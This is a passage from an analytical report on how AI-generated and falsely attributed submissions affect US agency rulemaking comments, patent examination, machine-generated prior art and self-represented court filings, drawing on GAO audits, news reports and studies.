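American federal agencies write many of the country's binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedure, which lawyers call notice and comment. *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and lets anyone interested comment on it. It then issues a final rule that responds to the comments, and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

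### What an agency owes the people who comment

The Act requires agencies to consider the relevant points in comments, but not to change a rule whenever someone objects. Courts also expect agencies to answer each significant comment, meaning roughly one that would call for a change to the rule if it were correct. They can strike down a rule if the agency fails to do so.

Agencies therefore do not count comments as votes. If one engineer points out that nobody makes a part the rule requires, the agency has to address that even if every other comment is favourable. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, told GAO that their legal obligations stay the same however many comments arrive. When many comments repeat the same arguments, staff have much more to read but few additional points to answer.

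Most proposed rules don't receive a large number of comments. GAO randomly selected ten proposed tax rules from the past nine years. Six received fewer than 20 comments each, including one that received none, while a rule on religious exemptions from health coverage requirements received 11,050.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

The most notorious flood of comments came in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Communications Commission had proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, reports that almost 22 million comments arrived by the deadline and another three million after it. Only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the system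 in the same second. The New York Attorney General concluded that 9.3 million comments carried false identities, and that a single submitter had sent more than seven million of them.

The article grew out of a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-1 on the same subject. The article and the recommendation distinguish three types of comments: mass comments, which are identical or nearly identical; computer-generated comments; and falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not send them. One comment can belong to several categories or to none, as hypothetical examples show.

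| Comment | Mass | Computer-generated | Falsely attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union member signs and sends the union's form letter | Yes | No | No |
| A campaigner writes a letter and signs a neighbour's name without asking | No | No | Yes |
| A program sends 50,000 copies of a text it generated, under stolen names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A farmer has a chatbot write up a real concern, then sends the letter | No | Not by ACUS's definition | No |

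ACUS defined computer-generated comments as those for which software, not a person, both writes the text and contacts the agency. The farmer still contacted the agency, so the letter falls outside the definition.

The categories call for different remedies. Text-matching software can reduce a mass campaign to a few letters, but it can't detect whether the people named on them agreed to sign. Checking identities could catch stolen names, but it wouldn't stop 50,000 real members of a group from each sending a chatbot's version of the same letter. The federal comment website accepts anonymous comments, so people need stolen names only to make an argument look popular, not to submit it.

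As GAO summarises it, the recommendation suggests that agencies use software to find duplicates, flag computer-generated comments, and consider posting one copy of a form letter or reporting how many people sent it. The 2022 article found no crisis and no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. But its interviews with agency staff took place in 2020, when a campaign that wanted 50,000 different letters still needed people to write them.

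### How the IRS handled 44,821 comments

The best evidence of how an agency handles AI-written comments comes from a tax rule. In August 2023 the IRS and its parent department, the Treasury, proposed that brokers report their customers' sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The federal website lists 44,821 comments on the proposal. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that people were burying their concerns by spamming the agency with AI-written letters.

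IRS officials told GAO that AI had increased both the number of comments and the work of reviewing them. They said it writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point. This makes duplicates harder to detect. A proposed rule on clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments, partly because interest groups handed out templates. Comments based on templates are easier to match.

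GAO found that, despite the rewording, the IRS's software for managing documents in lawsuits helped identify duplicates among the digital asset comments and sort the comments by how far they responded to the proposal. According to its contract, the software has no AI capabilities. The IRS has used it on only about five proposed rules. Uploading the comments and setting up accounts takes time, and officials sometimes find it quicker to do the work by hand.

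Officials said that the number of comments did not substantially change the timetable for either rule and that they had enough staff at the time. The first part of the digital asset rule came out in final form in July 2024, a little over ten months after the proposal. The IRS's January 2026 inventory of AI systems lists none for analysing comments on tax rules.

This counts against premise 4, the claim that a body that can neither add enough staff nor refuse to read submissions will hand review to AI. The IRS received tens of thousands of comments, some of them written with AI, and people handled them. Rough arithmetic suggests the workload was manageable. If reading and sorting a comment takes three minutes (an invented figure), 44,821 comments take about 2,240 hours, or a year and a quarter of one person's work. A team of ten could finish in under two months.

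The net neutrality docket was far larger than that of any tax rule. At three minutes each, the 6% of its comments that were unique would take about 37 working years to read, which is expensive but not absurd for a national regulator. If a language model had worded all 22 million comments differently, and the software could no longer match them, reading them would take about 610 working years. AI rewording could therefore create the overload that premise 4 assumes without increasing the number of comments.

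The IRS case has other limitations. The evidence that there were enough staff comes from officials, who have an interest in saying that they coped. GAO compared the agency's procedures with recommended practice but did not count the significant points in the comments that the final rules missed, so it can't rule out that officials kept to the timetable by reading faster. The comments also date from 2023 and early 2024, when chatbots were weaker and fewer people used them.

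GAO recommended that the IRS adopt procedures for identifying and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury refused, saying that its existing guidelines reflect long experience with mass comments and deliberately leave room for judgement. GAO answered that the IRS's handbook contains no specific guidance on mass comments. Officials had also admitted that they had no way to tell which comments AI helped to write. GAO's website still lists the recommendation as open.

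### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for some 17 million people in the Los Angeles area, voted on rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters towards electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Its board rejected them 7 to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails, which drew suspicion. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

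In February 2026 Hayley Smith of the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The article drew on public records, which district staff corroborated, and Government Technology reprinted it as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

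The district's staff had grown suspicious of the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they had no knowledge of one.

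The district said it could draw no definitive conclusion about the whole batch. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with anything from 15% to 95% of the letters being false. They were probably not random, since people asked about a letter they never wrote may be more likely to reply. The check proves that a few people's names appeared on letters they knew nothing about, but it gives little indication of how many such letters there were.

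AI's role in the campaign is even less certain. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them to clients for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Nobody has published an analysis of the emails that would show whether AI was used.

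It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Insiders told Smith that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", a claim that could help a consultant attract clients. But by Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so any of these pressures might have been enough.

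The Sierra Club announced in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 state and local elected officials had asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate formally. No investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, according to Takemura. At that time, the district was considering checking the letters more aggressively and using a secure portal for future comments.

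A smaller case near San Francisco suggests that the number of letters may not be the main problem. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI, paid by a business group, sent the regional air regulator at least 85 letters about a similar rule in the names of residents who had not written them. The regulator's staff noted the local opposition and recommended a year's delay. An official can read 85 letters in an afternoon, so neither more staff nor AI review would have helped. The regulator needed to know whether the senders were real. Identity checks, discussed later, address this problem.

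Both air regulators also had reason to care how many people objected. The South Coast board consists of elected and appointed members, who may reasonably want to know how the public feels, whereas a federal tax official has to answer arguments. False names therefore do more damage when a regulator considers the number of objectors.

California later enacted SB 1159, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. The law provides that an AI system is not a "person" who may take part under several state laws on rulemaking, public meetings and records. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

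Citing the South Coast case, the bill's author told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that AI had generated at least 20,000 comments, according to the committee's *SB 1159* (2026). CiviClick had already denied this. If the denial is true, the new ban would not have covered the campaign, because it applies only to false comments made with AI. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it creates barriers to participation and does little about fraud.

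### What agencies use AI for

Federal agencies use AI in rulemaking, but the better-documented projects concern writing and repealing rules more than reading comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) gives several examples from agencies' lists and press reports. The table lists them alongside the IRS's conventional software.

| Tool | What it does or would do | How well established |
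|---|---|---|
| IRS litigation software | Finds duplicates and groups comments, without AI | GAO confirmed it; used on about five rules |
| Comment tools at several agencies | Sort and categorise comments | Agencies report that they are developing them |
| Treasury tool | Identifies rules to repeal and drafts regulatory documents | The Treasury reports having it |
| Google's Gemini at the Department of Transportation | Would write proposed rules | Press reports of a plan |
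| "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" | Would automate the most laborious parts of rulemaking | Announced in 2025 by DOGE, a cost-cutting office since disbanded |

The comment tools do mostly clerical work, although sorting can hide a rare point, as the evaluations of Britain's Consult showed. Using AI for drafting delegates more judgment, because an official may adopt a draft's reasons without having thought of them. Using it to choose which rules to repeal delegates even more. DOGE said its tool could help eliminate half of all federal regulations, but that announcement is poor evidence of what any agency did with the tool.

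The Treasury reported an AI tool for drafting regulatory documents, but its tax agency, which had received 44,821 comments, had none for reading them. This does not fit well with the idea that volume drives adoption. Ascher attributes the government's interest in AI to a wish to repeal many rules with fewer staff. Staff cuts strain review capacity, as a surge in comments does, but an administration chooses to make them, so to that extent its turn to AI was also a choice.

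GAO used a language model in an audit to summarise the public's suggestions for which tax rules should come first. It warns in a footnote that other ways of using such a model might identify additional themes. Missing a theme is an acceptable risk in background research for an audit, but it would be more serious for an agency that has to answer every significant comment.

### Can an agency "consider" a comment that only software has read?

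No court appears to have ruled on whether AI analysis of comments meets the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. The IRS's lawyers told GAO in February 2026 that they would have to assess that question. They added that every unique comment needs consideration, whether or not AI wrote it. The law has therefore so far limited how much comment review the IRS delegates to AI.

The case for letting software summarise comments starts from existing practice, in which the official who signs a major rule has seldom read them. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute about livestock market fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it let subordinates sift and analyse the evidence first. A summary by software could be treated like one by a junior lawyer. If it catches every significant point and the agency answers them all, it is hard to see what any commenter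 has lost.

Ascher accepts the comparison with junior staff and concludes from it that somebody has to check the model's work. An agency should not use a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the job itself. A lawyer can easily check whether a model has read one court case correctly, but would struggle to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. Summaries of large comment records may also be hard to check, because the obvious way to find out what the model missed is to read the comments.

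Ascher proposes two ways around this. An agency could run the model on the comments from an old rule and compare the result with what its staff found at the time. It could also pick out some new comments that it independently believes are significant and check whether the model's summary includes them. Either test would give some idea of the tool's usual quality, but not show that it had caught every significant comment on the rule at hand. As the earlier arithmetic about 30 comments among 45,000 showed, a tool that is right 99% of the time can easily miss one.

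The case against using AI to review comments would hold even if it missed none. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida argues that the Act's procedure improves rules by making people think. Officials who have to write an answer to a critic sometimes discover partway through that the critic has a point. Aida imagines a housing agency that has AI draft its proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with one person looking over each draft. The final rule might seem unusually thorough, with individual replies to more commenters than ever. Yet nobody at the agency may have read even the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague.

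An agency acting in bad faith could tell an AI model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give an employee the same order, but the employee may develop doubts while writing and say so.

Aida concedes that officials are often attached to a proposal long before the comments arrive, so the old process may not have changed many minds either. There is some evidence that contact with commenters can help. In July 2025, GAO attended an IRS hearing at which five officials questioned two members of the public about a proposed rule on income from cloud computing. One speaker feared that the rule would affect other areas of tax, such as real estate trusts, and the agency's senior technical reviewer said that the speaker's answers had been useful. This was only one very small hearing, but it shows the sort of exchange that a summary would replace.

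The two sides disagree about the purpose of reading comments. If the only purpose is to find the points that need answers, software that finds them more reliably than people do ought to satisfy the law. If reading is also meant to expose officials to arguments that might change their minds, even a perfect summary may not be enough. Applied strictly, though, this second view would also rule out the human-written summaries that senior officials have always relied on. A defensible middle position is that software may help find the significant comments, but someone with a real say in the rule must read them personally.

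A court might never have to choose, because the Supreme Court said in a later *Morgan* decision, in 1941, that judges should not probe how an official reached a decision. That makes it hard for a challenger to find out who read what. A lawsuit would more likely concern a significant comment that the agency failed to answer, and whether a person or a program overlooked it would then matter little. Aida therefore wants agencies to disclose when they use AI in the process, and perhaps the prompts and models too, because otherwise the public and the courts may not notice that AI was used.

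### A bill to label mass comments

The June 2026 text of the *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, a House bill sponsored by Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments, and could post a single representative copy with the number of people who sent it. Within a year, each agency would also need a policy on how it posts and considers mass and computer-generated comments. GAO recommended much the same policy to the IRS, but the Treasury turned it down.

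The bill defines a computer-generated comment more broadly than ACUS does, covering any comment whose substance comes primarily from software. That would probably include the farmer's letter if the chatbot supplied most of the argument, though the farmer would still pass the check that the submitter is human. The bill does not direct agencies to reject or discount such a letter, and it provides that nothing in it affects how they consider mass comments.

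The bill's mass comment provisions apply to "substantively identical" letters as well as exact copies, which would include letters from one campaign that AI has reworded. But IRS officials say AI has made such letters harder to find, and the bill asks agencies only to make a reasonable determination where practicable. A larger gap is that the bill does not require anyone to check that the person named on a comment agreed to it. A campaign worker who typed in 20,000 emails under other people's names would pass the bill's test for a human submitter.

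One provision would supply missing evidence by requiring GAO to report, within two years of enactment, how common computer-generated comments are, how they affect rulemaking, and how common it expects them to be five years later. An earlier version of the bill, H.R. 7528, lapsed with the previous Congress. The new one will also lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

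## Patent applications and machine-generated prior art

A patent office has to examine each application separately, so software that groups duplicates would help little if AI led people to file many more applications.

### How examination works

The two main parts of a patent application are the specification, which describes the invention and how to make it, and the claims, which define what the patent would stop others from doing. An examiner checks that the invention is new, that it would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field, that the law allows patents on that kind of thing, and that the text describes it clearly. To judge novelty and obviousness, the examiner searches the prior art, which is everything already public, mostly older patents and technical literature. The examiner then sends the applicant a decision called an office action. After a rejection, the applicant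 can argue or amend the claims, and the examiner reviews the application again.

At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and the search can take half of that, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025). An examiner might get 16.6 hours for an application on a fishing lure and 27.7 for one on satellite communications. Examiners also have output targets, and a first office action earns 1.25 credits toward them while later steps earn at most 0.5. One examiner told GAO that this leaves four hours for a final rejection, even if the applicant has rewritten all the claims. Some examiners believe applicants do this on purpose. AI makes such rewriting easier, so it could add to examiners' work without increasing the number of applications.

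Patent offices also charge fees, and Kappos (2026), in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, told Congress that every dollar the USPTO spends comes from its users. A surge in applications therefore brings in money to hire examiners, which weakens premise 3, the claim that a review body can't add enough staff. New examiners need training, though, and changing the fees takes about two years. A fall in income can also leave the office short of examiners. Kappos, who ran the office from 2009 to 2013, recalled that it froze hiring after the 2009 downturn. By May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine.

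### Fewer American applications, more Australian amateurs

American patent applications fell 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019, after seven years of growth (Davis, *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth*, 2026). The total was 475,223, according to *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI examines patents. AI may still have increased filings, but if so, other factors reduced them by more. The patent office's director, John Squires, said in April 2026 that new applications had since increased, but he gave no figure and credited the office's own policies.

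Australian data show a surge in patent applications that a national total can hide. An inventor can file a provisional application for A$100 to secure an early filing date. Nobody examines it, and it lapses unless a standard application follows within a year. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) compared self-filed applications with those filed by patent attorneys.

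| January to October | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-filed provisional | 993 | 2,563 |
| Attorney-filed provisional | 2,456 | 2,416 |
| Self-filed standard | 373 | 559 |
| Attorney-filed standard | 24,238 | 21,600 |

Self-filed provisional applications had averaged 934 over the same months of the previous five years. In 2025 they outnumbered those filed by attorneys for the first time in at least three decades. Most of the self-filers, 1,121 people and 349 companies, had not appeared on any earlier application since 2010. The most frequent filer submitted 48, but the top five together accounted for only about 5% of the total.

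Mark Summerfield, who writes the Patentology blog, can think of no plausible explanation except generative AI for the jump in self-filed applications. The suddenness of the jump, after years of stable numbers, supports this. Summerfield found no recently published standard application that looked AI-drafted, but most of the self-filed ones were still secret at the time.

AI would be expected to affect provisionals more, because writing makes up most of the effort of filing one. Suppose an inventor values the work of drafting at A$1,000, and AI removes 90% of it. The total burden of a provisional falls from A$1,100 to A$200, or by 82%. If a standard application needs the same drafting plus A$10,000 in fees and professional help, its burden falls from A$11,000 to A$10,100, or by only 8%. (All these figures except the A$100 fee are invented.)

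Few of the extra provisionals are likely to reach an examiner. In 2017 Summerfield found that more than 90% of self-filed provisionals led to no further action. If a tenth of the 2025 batch become standard applications, that will add about 256, while standard filings as a whole fell by 2,357 over the same ten months. Even if half went ahead, they would not make up for the fall. But those that go ahead might take longer to examine. Summerfield expects amateurs to use AI to answer examiners' reports without understanding either the reports or the replies.

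Something similar may be happening with trademarks. In the United States, a business can apply to reserve a brand name it intends to use but has not yet used. The share of such applications has risen over two years. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* see signs of AI use and of lawyers filing many applications at once to find out which succeed.

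A large company can also afford to file standard applications in bulk. Patentology relays a report that the Japanese technology group SoftBank had increased its patent filings to about five times those of Canon, the second-largest applicant, and that AI was probably a factor. Summerfield worries more about this kind of filing than about the amateurs, because a sophisticated applicant could surround one invention with dozens of overlapping applications. In Japan, examiners consider an application only if someone requests and pays for examination within three years. Much of the work from SoftBank's filings may therefore not have reached them yet, and some of it never will.

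### A backlog older than ChatGPT

The USPTO announced that its backlog of unexamined applications peaked at 837,928 in January 2025 and had fallen to 776,995 by 6 April 2026. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, an audit published in November 2026, reports that it was down to about 756,000 by August.

The fall in filings explains much of this. Applications fell 9% to 475,223 in 2025, about 47,000 fewer than in 2024. If those 47,000 had arrived and examiners had worked at the same pace, the backlog would have shrunk by about 14,000 by April 2026, not 61,000.

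The office also got more work out of its examiners. GAO reports that it made them review more applications, cut their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. These results don't show how much AI contributed. The average wait for a final decision grew by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026. Part of that increase may come from clearing the oldest applications, because their long waits enter the average only when they are finished. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. Unless that rate falls, GAO thinks the office is unlikely to bring the backlog below its goal of 599,000 before 2031.

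The backlog was last that low in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Before the 2026 fiscal year, the office had gone nearly a decade without issuing more first decisions than it received new applications. AI-written applications can't have caused a shortage of examiners' time that started years earlier. Examiners had an AI tool for finding similar documents by 2022, and by September 2023 they had run more than 1.3 million searches with AI features. The office expanded its AI search while filings were falling.

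This gives some support to premise 4, since an overloaded office did turn to AI. But the pressure came from a long-standing gap between filings and staff, and the office also hired more people and raised quotas. It would have had much the same reasons to buy the tools if the same backlog had contained no AI-written applications.

### What the American tools do

The office's most public experiment is the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program (ASAP!), which began in October 2025. Applicants must ask to join on the day they file. Software then compares the application with American and foreign patent documents and sends the applicant up to ten of them, ranked by relevance, before an examiner starts work. Borella explains on the blog Patent Docs that the applicant can then amend the claims, ask for a delay, abandon the application and recover the search fee, or do nothing. The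 examiner doesn't have to use the list.

The software therefore makes no decisions, and the applicant acts on its results. If the pilot works, some applicants will withdraw weak applications or narrow their claims before an examiner spends 20 hours on them. That would reduce the office's workload without examiners delegating anything to the software.

Few applicants have tried the pilot. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* reports that the office had received 169 requests and granted 76 by 16 April 2026, even though it had dropped the $450 fee in March. A USPTO notice (2026) extended the pilot to 1 June to gather more information about its effectiveness, with a target of at least 3,200 applications. If the 76 were spread evenly, each of the eight technical divisions involved would have nine or ten, too few to show whether the searches work better in software than in chemistry. The office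 does not appear to have published an evaluation.

Accounts also differ on what the software searches for. According to the launch notice, described in IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool*, it would take the claims into account. But Borella relays a conference report that Squires promised a second version that will "actually search the claims", which suggests that the first relied on the specification. This could matter a great deal, because if an application describes a whole bicycle but claims only a new brake lever, a search based on the specification will mostly find documents about bicycles.

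Some users have been scathing in comments under news articles. One attorney wrote that three of the ten documents in a client's results were barely relevant and the other seven useless. A commenter who claimed to be an examiner said that a free Google Patents search gives results twice as good as the office's internal tool. These comments are unverified, and people with satisfactory results have less reason to post, so the comments are evidence of discontent but can't establish an error rate.

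The office's own surveys are older but better evidence. In early 2024, 46% of examiners were dissatisfied with their prior art search tools, which include more than AI. In 2023, examiners said that the AI tools made examination take longer and were not yet useful. GAO found that the office counted how often examiners used AI search but had not assessed whether it helped them find better prior art.

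A search tool can more easily help an examiner reject a claim than grant a patent. A rejection may need only one good document, which the examiner can read to check that the software was right. Before granting a patent, the examiner has to be reasonably confident that no such document exists, and a list of ten poor matches could mean either that the invention is new or that the search was bad. One study that GAO cites found that American courts invalidate about 40% of the patents they rule on. Those patents are not typical, but they show that missed prior art and other mistakes can go unnoticed until someone pays for a lawsuit.

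Other tools affect examiners' daily work more. *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reports that the office's language model tool, Scout, has more than 7,000 users and that another tool has summarised over 100,000 applications for examiners. The office's chief information officer said that in its approach "the examiner leads", and examiners still sign the decisions. But usage figures don't show whether examiners read the application after reading the summary. Under the test used earlier, an examiner who skips the full text has delegated part of the review, because they probably wouldn't notice if the summary left something out.

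The office is also considering software that drafts office actions. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) quotes acting patents commissioner Barry Schindler as saying that AI agents could shorten review to a year because "you can pick up the phone and have conversations." On that view, examiners would spend more time talking with applicants. They could also get higher quotas, as they did during the recent effort to cut the backlog.

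The trademark tool, Class ACT, has had an easier start. Since March 2026 it has sorted new applications into the standard categories of goods and services and added codes that help people find similar images or names. This used to take several months and now happens immediately. IPWatchdog calls the launch successful but gives no error rates. Trademark examiners review the output before it takes effect, and this is easy because they can see from a logo whether the code for "bird" is right.

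### How well AI drafts and examines patents

In the comparison of human and AI-drafted patents mentioned earlier, Chai and colleagues at the patent software company Patsnap gave each of two drafting tools the abstracts, claims, technical descriptions and drawings of 40 human-written patents. The table gives the average number of defects.

| Defects per document | Human | Eureka | MindFlowing |
|---|---|---|---|
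| Serious technical faults | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Text that doesn't match the drawings | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Minor technical faults | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All defects, including other types | 7.1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

Serious faults were about six times as common in the AI drafts as in the human ones, and included descriptions that contradicted the claims. MindFlowing's drafts were about half as long as the human ones, so its defect rate per word was more than three times as high. Eureka, which did better, is Patsnap's own product.

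Those results date from 2025. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones. Both companies sell or promote AI, so the claim needs supporting figures, but the tools have probably improved a lot. In-house lawyers also know what to ask for, while an inventor working alone may not realise that a missing detail generally can't be added later without giving up the original filing date.

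Wang and colleagues built PatRe, a test of patent examination, from the full correspondence on 480 recent American patents. Models had to write the examiner's office actions and, separately, the applicant's replies. The researchers tested four proprietary models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

No model matched the examiner's actual decision more than 52.8% of the time. A program that approved everything would have scored 44.6%, the share of office actions in the collection that were approvals. The models mostly erred by rejecting applications that examiners had approved, citing nonexistent conflicts with prior art. Giving them the documents that the examiner had used did not reliably improve their decisions.

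The models were much better at arguing for the applicant. GPT-5-mini's replies addressed 90.5% of the examiner's objections and averaged 9.2 out of 10 for quality, compared with about 5 for its office actions. Another language model gave these scores, but they agreed fairly well with those of human experts. Replying is easier because the office action lists the points to answer, while an examiner has to find the problems first. Still, the gap favours applicants, who could produce a competent reply in minutes, while the examiner would have four hours to deal with it and no equally good assistant.

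Newer models may well have closed the gap. The tested models are all small, cheap or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published PatRe scores for the current leaders. The older results already show fast progress. Without prior art to consult, GPT-4o-mini matched 24.4% of decisions and its successor, GPT-5-mini, matched 51.4%, while the share of objections answered rose from 27.8% to 90.5%. An office that bought a drafting tool based on the current models' reputation would still need to test it on applications that deserved approval, because an unjustified rejection costs the applicant money and gives the examiner another round of work.

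### Prior art that nobody invented

AI can also add to examiners' work from outside the application process. An invention must be new compared with everything already public, so anyone who publishes a description of it first can prevent a later patent. Companies have long published minor ideas for this reason. In 2016 the artist and engineer Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, which automatically recombines phrases from existing patents and puts the results online. Reben acknowledged that most would be nonsense but hoped that a few would block patents on obvious ideas. The French company Cloem generates many variations of a client's patent claim, which the client can publish to stop competitors from patenting them.

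Random recombination is unlikely to describe a particular invention. If a claim has eight elements and each has 50 plausible alternatives, there are 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, combinations. Ten million published texts would cover about one in four million of them. A language model can do much better because it can leave out absurd combinations and generate mostly those an engineer might try next.

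American law sets two main hurdles for such texts. The first is public accessibility, meaning that an interested person skilled in the field could have found the document with reasonable effort. In a 1986 case, *In re Hall*, a single thesis in a German university library qualified because the library had catalogued it. One text among ten million unsorted ones might not qualify, even if it is online. Better search software could change that by making such a text easier to find, which would strengthen the argument that it was accessible all along.

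The second requirement is enablement. To show that an invention isn't new, a single document must describe every element of the claim and teach a skilled person enough to make it without undue experimentation. The phrase "a battery with a ceramic separator that prevents fires," for example, doesn't teach anyone how to make one. But *In re Antor Media*, a 2012 appeals court decision, lets examiners presume that a publication is enabling until the applicant shows otherwise. An inventor might therefore have to spend money showing that a paragraph no person has ever thought about isn't enabling. Even a text that isn't enabling can count as evidence that an invention was obvious, for whatever it does teach.

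In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether prior art needs a human author and whether AI-generated disclosures should be treated differently. It also asked at what point the volume of such disclosures might block too many patents or make relevant documents too hard to find. It does not appear to have issued guidance on these questions since. Its revised guidance of November 2025, summarised by IPWatchdog, concerns who counts as an inventor and treats AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment.

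Generated text could burden examiners even if it never blocked a patent. Suppose the document that would defeat a claim ranks 40th in a search and the examiner has time to look at 100. If two machine-written lookalikes rank alongside each of the 39 documents above it, the key document drops to 118th and the examiner never sees it. The office would then grant a patent that it should have refused, which is the opposite of what Reben intended.

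American applicants must disclose relevant prior art that they know about, and some send very long lists. In a USPTO experiment, when a list had more than 100 documents, examiners spent three to four of their 20 hours reviewing it in about 41% of cases. In a second test, one group of examiners made their decision before looking at the list. About 93% of them did not change their first office action after seeing it, according to preliminary results reported by GAO. Officials think applicants may send so much because they fear being accused of hiding something. An applicant who came across a vaguely similar machine-written text would have the same reason to list it.

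For now, this burden is probably small. Examiners mostly search patents and published applications, and All Prior Art is in neither collection. AI-written patent applications will be included in those searches, because offices generally publish standard applications whether or not they later grant a patent. A company could file thousands of AI-written variations and abandon them after publication, and they could still block its competitors' patents. An office can't exclude published applications from a search the way it could exclude a website of random text.

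## Court filings

Courts have less freedom than most review bodies to refuse filings. Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal civil cases since 1789. Since *Haines v. Kerner*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to read self-represented litigants' filings generously, looking past technical mistakes for a claim that might be valid. A clumsy complaint can therefore take a judge more work than one written by a lawyer. The number of federal judgeships is unlikely to grow soon, because only Congress can create them, and its last broad expansion was in 1990.

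German social courts are even more open, because most claimants pay no court fee and the judges have to establish the facts themselves. The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that judges must examine AI-generated arguments as carefully as any others.

### More federal cases, and more paper in each

Shah and Levy studied about 4.5 million American federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of filings. Then their number and share rose quickly:

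| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The number of cases filed by lawyers hardly changed, so the new cases added to the existing workload. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who, unlike defendants, choose to go to court. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896.

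The self-represented share grew most in cases where the main task is to set out the facts in good order, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. It barely moved in fields that need long expert work, such as patents and securities fraud. One would expect this pattern if AI helped people write complaints but couldn't run a lawsuit for them.

The contrast is weaker in proportional terms. If 3% of plaintiffs in a field have no lawyer, their number can double without raising their share of all plaintiffs much. Shah and Levy's own records show that self-represented cases in the complex group had 82% more docket entries per court by spring 2025, almost entirely because there were more of these cases.

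Some of them may have come from Vermont, where self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the extra filers were immigrants asking the court to make the immigration service decide a delayed application, a type of case the study counts as complex. Online guides explained how to file these cases. One guide's writer had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and paid a lawyer on a freelance site $150 to improve it.

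Docket entries are the items on a case's official record, such as motions, responses, orders and hearing notices. In the 54 districts with full records, self-represented cases used to average 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By spring 2025 they averaged 23.3, or 38% more. Because there were also far more cases, total entries per court rose by 158%. Entries per case also rose when everyone had a lawyer, from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers may be using AI to write more too.

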